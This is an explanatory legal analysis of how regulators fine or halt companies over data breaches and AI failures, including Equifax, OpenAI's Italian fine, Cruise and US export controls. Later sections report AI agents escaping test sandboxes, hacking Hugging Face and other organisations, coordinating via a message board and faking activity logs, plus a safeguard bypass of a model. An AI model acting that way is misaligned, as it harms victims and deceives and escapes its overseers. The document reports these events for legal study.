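Voters weigh many issues at an election, and people who have suffered a serious injustice are usually a small minority. In the Dutch case, some of the parents whose scores the model raised could not vote in the March 2021 election, because only Dutch citizens can vote for the national parliament.

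## What do data breaches show about the power to fine?

The Dutch Data Protection Authority could fine the tax administration because its childcare model used people's nationality, which is personal data. Data protection law is often the first law to apply to an AI failure, because most AI systems handle information about people. The GDPR did not have to be rewritten for AI because it covers almost any organised use of information about an identifiable living person, whether by staff or by software. Every EU country has an authority that can demand a company's records, order it to stop using the data and fine it.

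If an AI agent mistakenly shuts down a factory without touching anyone's personal data, the data protection authority has no case, however costly the mistake. Even when personal data is involved, the authority judges only how the company handled it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February into sexualised images that users of the social network X made with its Grok chatbot. The inquiry's legal basis is that the images involve the personal data of people in Europe, including children. An equally degrading picture of an invented person would normally fall outside the inquiry. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) point out in *X faces formal Irish data-protection probe over Grok’s sexualized images* that the European debate about Grok had mostly concerned the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

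Regulators have punished companies for data breaches for much longer than for AI failures, so breaches provide the better record of what fines achieve.

### Equifax and the agency that could not fine

In 2017 hackers broke into Equifax, one of the three big American credit-reporting companies, through a flaw in its web software. Equifax had received a warning about the flaw in March but had not fixed it on the system the hackers used. They took the names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers of about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company.

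In July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly $700 million, to settle with several regulators at once, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), which protects American consumers. About $300 million went to a fund for the people affected, according to Next TV's *Equifax Settles FTC, States' Breach Investigation*, and Equifax had to add up to $125 million if that ran out. The states that joined the settlement received $175 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Equifax agrees to pay US$700M to settle U.S. data breach probe* (2019). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises financial companies, announced a civil penalty of $100 million, which works out to 68 cents for each person affected.

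The FTC led the announcement of the Equifax settlement but collected no penalty of its own. The law it mainly relies on bans unfair and deceptive business practices, but generally doesn't let it seek a civil penalty for a first violation. The FTC also accused Equifax of breaking a rule on protecting financial data, but Congress had attached no civil penalty to that rule either. The FTC could get a court order that required Equifax to run a proper security programme and have outsiders assess it every two years, and it could seek penalties if Equifax broke that order. Two days after the Equifax settlement, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, which was possible because Facebook had broken a 2012 order.

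People who already had credit monitoring could ask for up to $125 in cash, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay about 248,000 people in full. So many people applied that the FTC warned within days that each would get far less.

The Equifax hackers took data on up to 15 million people in Britain. In 2018 the information commissioner fined Equifax's British company £500,000, the most allowed by the law in force at the time of the breach. In 2023, six years after the breach, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial companies, fined the same company £11.2 million. The size of the fine depended heavily on which regulator imposed it.

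### Three Australian breaches

A court first imposed a civil penalty under Australia's 1988 Privacy Act in October 2025, against the pathology business Australian Clinical Labs. In February 2022 hackers attacked Medlab Pathology, which Australian Clinical Labs had recently bought, and took the personal information of more than 223,000 people. The company told the privacy regulator on 10 July, and the regulator sued on 2 November 2023, according to Johnson Winter Slattery (2025). The company admitted that it could have reported the breach within two or three days of having reasonable grounds to believe it had happened, but took about three weeks longer, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke.

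The Federal Court ordered it to pay A$5.8 million, three years and eight months after the attack. Of that, A$4.2 million was for failing to protect the data, and the rest was for assessing the breach poorly and reporting it late. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, called the orders a "notable deterrent".

At the time of the breach, the maximum penalty was A$2.22 million per contravention. The judge counted one contravention of the duty to protect data for each person affected, so the theoretical maximum for that failure alone was about A$495 billion. The company and the regulator agreed on a much smaller penalty and asked the court to approve it. The total penalty was about A$26 per person affected.

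The other two cases are much larger. Hackers took data on about 9.5 million people from Optus, a telephone company, in September 2022, and on 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, a health insurer, a few weeks later. The regulator sued Medibank in June 2024, and Medibank said it would defend the case (iTnews, *Medibank taken to court by Australia’s privacy watchdog*). The regulator sued Optus in August 2025, almost three years after the breach, alleging that Optus had failed to protect the data since October 2019 (Pollock, 2025, *OAIC takes Optus to court over 2022 data breach*). Both cases were still pending when the court penalised Clinical Labs, according to MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*.

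These two breaches led Parliament to raise the maximum fine in December 2022. The maximum is now the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained, or 30% of its turnover over the relevant period. The higher limits do not apply to the two breaches, because a court applies the maximum in force when the conduct happened. Mi3 notes that Optus therefore faces the old limit. The rule is fair, since a company cannot respond to a penalty that does not yet exist, but it means that a government that raises fines after a breach can use them only for later conduct.

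Even under the old limit, the maximum penalty for Optus is about A$21 trillion, because the case alleges one contravention per person. That is roughly 200 times the market value of Optus's owner, Singtel, which The New Daily (2025) put at A$101.5 billion. No court could impose a penalty that large, and such a high maximum gives a judge little help in choosing a figure. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the two sides agree or on comparison with the one earlier case.

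The privacy penalty looks small beside penalties under other Australian laws. In September 2025 a court ordered Optus to pay A$100 million for unconscionably selling phones and contracts to hundreds of people, the consumer regulator ACCC reported. Cedar News' *Australian watchdog secures $8M Court order against Bendigo and Adelaide, Australia Bank* (2026) describes an $8 million order over a 2023 incident in which a hacker reached about 257 bank accounts. That order works out to about $31,000 per account.

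The regulator had tried per-person counting before. It sued Facebook in 2020 for exposing about 311,000 Australians' data to a personality-quiz app, and in December 2024 it accepted an A$50 million payment scheme with no penalty. Insurance Business' *US state court slams Meta with a fine bigger than the GDP* (2026) notes that a US state with less than a tenth of Australia's population won many times that amount from the same company in October 2026, also by counting per person.

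### SolarWinds and the protection of investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors. It has no general power to punish poor computer security, but it can sue a company that misleads people who buy its shares. In October 2023 it tried to use this power against SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network software, which about 18,000 customers installed. The hackers used it to break into some of those customers' systems, including those of several US government departments. Investigators discovered the attack in December 2020.

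The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It was the agency's first cybersecurity case to include fraud claims and to name an executive, according to Mondaq. The SEC alleged that a security statement on the company's website described strong password and access controls while staff were complaining internally about serious weaknesses. Listed companies must also keep "internal accounting controls" that protect their assets. The SEC argued, more boldly, that software and source code are assets, so bad security broke this law too.

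In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the accounting argument, holding that the law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity controls, as Perkins Coie explains. If he had accepted it, the SEC could have policed the security of every listed company in the United States, and perhaps how well each one controls its AI agents. He let the fraud claim over the website statement continue.

The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case and got only a promise not to sue the government over it (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025)). The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion. The dismissal is permanent, so no court will decide whether the website statement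 defrauded investors. Almost five years after the attack was discovered, the SEC had collected no penalty from SolarWinds.

The agency did better with smaller claims. In October 2024, four technology companies attacked by the same hackers paid nearly $7 million in total to settle charges that they had played down the effects on their own systems. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it told investors its agents were under control while its engineers reported the opposite. The claim would not apply to a developer that had said nothing false, however badly its agents behaved.

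In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. An incident that badly hurts a few people may not be material.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company blocked access there. The Garante suspended the order on 11 April, on condition that OpenAI check users' ages, explain how it used personal data for training and let people object.

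The fine came 19 months after the bug. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million, in three parts:

- €9 million for training its models without first identifying a legal basis, for telling people too little about it and for having no age checks.
- €5.68 million for failing to run a public information campaign as the Garante had ordered in 2023.
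- €320,000 for not reporting the breach to the Garante. Only about 440 Italian users were potentially affected, and OpenAI had notified another country's authority, which had no jurisdiction.

The breach that started the case accounted for about 2% of the fine.

OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023 was $1,029,186,389, or about €948.5 million. The €15 million fine was 1.58% of that, or less than six days' revenue. The Garante also offered to close the case for half the fine, less than three days' revenue, if OpenAI paid within 60 days. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 4% was about €37.9 million, so the €9 million part of the fine was less than a quarter of the maximum for those failures. Delay further reduced the burden, because OpenAI's revenue had reportedly grown to about $3.7 billion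 in 2024, and the fine was roughly 0.4% of that.

OpenAI never had to pay the fine. It appealed, and in March 2025 a court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the civil court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lacked jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority for cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so each country's authority could act against it. OpenAI set up an Irish company four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised this as its European base on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened formal proceedings, and it argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. Judge Damiana Colla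 disagreed and held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. She also objected that, under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the violations before it knew which authority could punish them.

Judge Colla did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations and advises AI companies that their choice of country affects who can fine them. *Establish, Then Escape?* (European Law Blog) finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap covering ChatGPT's launch. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled decision was the only final decision by any European authority about that period.

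Ireland's data protection authority may be slow to act. In January 2025 an EU court rejected the authority's attempt to avoid widening an investigation into Meta that began with a complaint made on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect.

### Do fines deter?

A fine deters a company that expects it to cost more than obeying the law. That expectation depends on how large the fine is, how likely it is and how soon it comes. Figures collected by PPC Land, a marketing news site, suggest that companies are unlikely to pay one. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. The campaign group noyb says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies.

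These figures probably make the power to fine look weaker than it is. Many GDPR cases are small complaints that nobody would expect to end in a fine, and much of the uncollected Irish money is tied up in appeals that the companies may lose, though they may also win. Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

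The record of repeat offences is no more encouraging. The University of Melbourne's *A $100 million fine for ‘appalling’ predatory sales practices* reports that Telstra, Optus's main rival, had paid A$50 million in 2021 for similar practices, and questions whether civil penalties work. One competitor repeating the offence is weak evidence that they don't, because nobody can count the companies that improved after reading about Telstra. Delay also weakens any lesson. In June 2026 Australia's privacy regulator found that Optus had failed to protect customers with unlisted numbers between 2015 and 2019, after an investigation announced in 2021 (Telecompaper's *Privacy watchdog finds Optus breached privacy obligations over White Pages*). Many of the managers responsible had probably moved on by then.

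There is better evidence that orders to stop change what companies do. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that within weeks of the Italian order in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and added an age check. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Each company risked losing access to users or data immediately, while a fine would have come years later.

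The Rome judgment left national authorities' emergency powers largely intact. The GDPR still lets any of them impose temporary measures for up to three months in an urgent case. If ChatGPT exposed Italians' conversations again, the Garante could probably order OpenAI to stop using their data, but it would normally have to leave any fine to Ireland's regulator.

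## Which US regulators can stop an AI product?

A US regulator can stop an AI product quickly if the product needs a permit or comes under a recall law, as self-driving cars and medical devices do. No federal agency has a general power to switch off an AI model, and the United States has no federal data protection authority that could order a company to stop using people's data, as Italy's authority did with OpenAI. To act on a chatbot or an AI agent, a federal agency has to find an older law that applies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's best models offline within hours, but many lawyers doubt that export law covers them.

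### Cruise and its permits

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman there, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning Cruise employees described the crash on a video call to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but left the dragging out of both its written report and its follow-up report on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on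 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars. In an order quoted in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety*, the DMV said that Cruise did not show officials the footage of the dragging and that they learned of it from another government agency.

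On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars, effective immediately and with no end date. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites regulations that allow this when the department determines that the cars are not safe for the public, or when the manufacturer has misrepresented safety information. The department did not have to go to court. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

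NHTSA could not have done the same, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles and there is no federal permit to suspend. Its main tool is the recall, which it can order after an investigation if a manufacturer will not act. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update about a month after the crash, according to the Associated Press report *NHTSA* (Chapman, 2024). By then, the suspension had taken its driverless cars off California's roads.

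The penalties took longer. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services, could fine Cruise $7,500 a day, and by its count Cruise had gone 15 days without giving it a full account. Cruise offered $75,000, and the commission told it to explain why it should not pay $112,500. Cruise paid the higher sum, the legal maximum, in a settlement that Claims Journal (2024) reported in June. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.

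That November, Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors filed a charge but would not pursue it if Cruise cooperated with investigators, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise failed to tell officials, not for running over or dragging the woman. An agency can prove that a report is incomplete by comparing it with a video, while proving that software was unreasonably dangerous takes engineers and often years. But the suspension probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines. Cruise had no driverless taxi income while it tried to win back its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December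 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

California could act fast because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, and federal officials could catch the omission because Cruise had to report crashes within a day. A frontier AI developer needs no comparable permit to release a model.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar power over software that diagnoses or treats illness. Many AI devices need its clearance before sale, which manufacturers usually get by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, normally within 30 days. If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it, and can then order a recall. Companies usually recall devices before the agency orders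 them to.

The FDA's jurisdiction over software depends on the manufacturer's intended use. If an American hospital used the faulty triage model from the earlier example, the FDA could probably stop its use nationwide. The agency would have a much harder time acting against a general chatbot that gave the same bad advice about chest pain, because the developer does not sell the chatbot as a medical product.

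### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that covers most companies. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can also demand information without suing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

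The Equifax settlement showed that the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first violation. AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) took away the agency's quickest way of getting refunds. The FTC had won a $1.27 billion order against Scott Tucker, a payday lender, under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not let courts order repayment. The FTC can still seek money when a company breaks a specific rule, or through a slower procedure that starts inside the agency.

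AMG left in place the FTC's power to seek injunctions, which matters more than refunds for stopping an AI product. But section 13(b) covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and a federal appeals court held in 2019 that a past violation is not enough. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers in July and the developer sealed its test environment in August, the FTC would have to show that another break-in was about to happen.

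The FTC came closest to banning an AI product in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In a settlement in December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. It paid no fine and had already turned the system off. The order did not apply to other shops that used similar software.

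A new FTC majority can also undo an earlier order. In 2024 the agency barred the AI writing company Rytr from offering a service that generated customer reviews, because people could use it to post fake ones. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after the new majority concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. Its objection has some force, since almost any general-purpose model can write a fake review. But if the FTC will not act until somebody misuses a tool, it can do little to prevent harm from a dangerous model.

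### The computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, is a closer match for an agent that breaks into a computer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A person who knowingly did this would be committing a crime. But prosecutors have to prove intent or knowledge, and by August no court had decided how that requirement applies when an AI system acts without a person directing it, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

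Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) predicts that courts will treat an agent as a tool when its user told it to hack. If the instruction was vague, the case would depend largely on whether the break-in was so foreseeable that the user knowingly took part in it. A user who deliberately avoids finding out what the agent is doing might still count as knowing under the doctrine of wilful blindness. Prosecutors would have the most trouble with a break-in that neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated.

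Cohen and colleagues see a possible route to prosecution in the part of the Act that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet, as OpenAI did. But recklessness applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

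The best precedent they cite has the same problem. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI meant its models to attack targets inside a closed test. The case against Anthropic looks weaker still, because its models had been told they had no internet access and a configuration error had connected them.

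A developer will find it harder to say it was surprised next time, because every large AI company now knows that a model can get out of a test. Alston & Bird lists ignored warnings and disabled safety controls among the evidence that could help prove intent. A conviction would usually bring a fine, and perhaps probation during which a court could impose conditions on the company, but it would not automatically take a model out of use.

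Victims can also sue under the Act and ask for an injunction. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has no plans to do so, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The paper also reports that on 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose shopping agent had used Amazon customers' accounts. Perplexity's agent was working for those customers, so the ruling gives little guidance on a model that acts on nobody's behalf.

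### What investors and CISA must be told

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and the SEC can now penalise it for misleading shareholders in its public reports. The SEC's rule on disclosing serious cybersecurity incidents within four business days is of limited use here because it concerns a company's own information systems. If Claude broke into a hospital's network during a test, Anthropic would probably not have to report it under that rule unless the incident also compromised Anthropic's own systems.

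Rules on misleading statements could reach further. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic published its July findings before it listed, so shareholders would have little basis for claiming that it hid them. Its legal risk would be much greater if it warned that its agents "could" break into outside systems while concealing that they had done so again. The SEC could then seek penalties, but it cannot make a company withdraw a model.

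The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, does not yet have its main power to require incident reports. A 2022 law requires it to write a rule making operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. It held public meetings in June 2026 to hear more views (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. On 10 November the review was still pending, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

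Once the rule takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that nobody outside government knows exactly which companies the rule will cover, because the final text is not public. The duty to report falls on the victim, so if an AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to tell CISA, but the agent's developer would not. Victims cannot report break-ins they have not noticed, and two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic found the activity in its own records.

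### The order against Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so within hours it cut off access for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

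The dispute was about a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found it, that it gave users the working parts of a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and were also present in other public models. Neither side described an attack on anyone.

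Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

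Commerce's legal position is weakest on whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

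Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own system on a model's answers to thousands of questions, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, since export rules do not treat a technology as released merely because someone could extract it. Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, which is that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. But the letter restricted entire models rather than particular answers.

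Anthropic chose to cooperate with the government instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, did sue on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce allowed a limited group of vetted organisations to use Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The order ended only a week after the customer sued, so a court probably never had to decide whether it was lawful.

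The episode showed that the federal government can take a frontier model off the market in one evening, but export law was an awkward way to do it. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable with the same flaw. The order also gave Anthropic no published safety standard to meet. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to block models, Congress should write standards and a procedure for it. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

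### Federal action on the break-ins

The federal government's public response to the July break-ins, which affected real companies, was much milder than its response to Fable's flaw. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment on the Hugging Face attack. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack computers, but it created no new offence. No federal charge over the break-ins appears to have followed.

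The same order led to Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led programme that collects reports of software flaws and speeds up repairs (Faegre Drinker, *AI Briefing*, 2026). Gold Eagle can help fix a flaw that an agent exploited, but it cannot order the agent's developer to do anything. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but Congress would have to pass a law to restrict a model.

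Commerce could perhaps have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. But the model involved in the attack was unreleased, so the letter would mainly have kept OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing it, while American staff continued the same tests.

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to get approval for a frontier model or to report an incident involving one. It had passed laws on narrower AI problems, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. The laws that specifically require frontier developers to report incidents are state laws.

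### Attempts to override state AI laws

Under a rule called pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year, but the final version did not include it.

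In December 2025 President Trump tried another route, an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and make some broadband funding conditional on states not having them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution. There is no general federal AI law, so state laws have little to conflict with. Arguing that state laws unfairly burden trade between states also became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms affected were in other states.

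The White House sent Congress recommendations for a law pre-empting state AI laws in March 2026, but Congress had not passed one by December. California's law on frontier AI is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027.

Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable case, because developers release the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules would cost a lot to follow without necessarily making it safer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also accept that the federal government will often have to take the lead on national security threats, because states lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. But they want states to collect better reports and share them with federal officials, which some state laws currently restrict. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal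 reporting duty, federal officials would have to rely on developers to volunteer the facts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July.

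## What could California do about the Hugging Face attack?

California officials could demand documents from OpenAI and sue it, but none of them could halt its tests without a judge's order. They were still better placed to act than officials in any other state, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, was the only state law of its kind in force in July 2026. The state's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Four months after the attack, the attorney general sued OpenAI under much older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

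### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. On 16 July it disclosed the breach, which it attributed to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. It had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, and nobody appears to have told them to. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems the public could not yet use. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a day before the attack was announced,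 OpenAI had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that outside investigators from two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found in late August that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

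The investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Their work covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had investigated. A court would need to know all of this to decide whether OpenAI was careless.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

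SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For models below the computing threshold, the law encourages reports but doesn't require them, regardless of how serious the incident is.

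The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require serious harm. Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and the same is true of losing control of a model. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported an injury.

Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack was the right kind of event, because the definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, as well as a model evading its developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

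The remaining kind is deception, which does not require anyone to be hurt. It has three conditions, each open to argument: the model must have deceived its developer to evade controls or monitoring, the deception must have happened outside a test meant to provoke it, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the agents might only have used every available means to complete their task, and nobody had reported whether they tried to hide their actions. The August findings weaken that doubt, because an agent that fakes its activity log misleads whoever reads the log. OpenAI could still argue that deception requires intent and that software has none.

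KQED reported that the law's exception for tests expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking skills in a closed environment and, as far as anyone knows, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of the models' actions, and that an intrusion with small losses is far less serious than mass injury. But hundreds of agents cooperated in attacking a real company, and OpenAI says it did not notice until Hugging Face told it. Similar behaviour in a hospital's or bank's network could plausibly cause harm on the scale the law describes. A judge could reasonably rule either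 way on this condition.

The developer has to make this judgement first, since officials usually do not know about the incident until the developer reports it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law has this backwards, because a developer needs the information that reports are meant to produce before it can decide whether to report.

Even a mandatory report might have added little, because OpenAI had already published most of the required information voluntarily. The report would have had to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with OpenAI's internal use of the model. If the duty applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident by 21 July, the report was due by 5 August.

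### The office that receives reports

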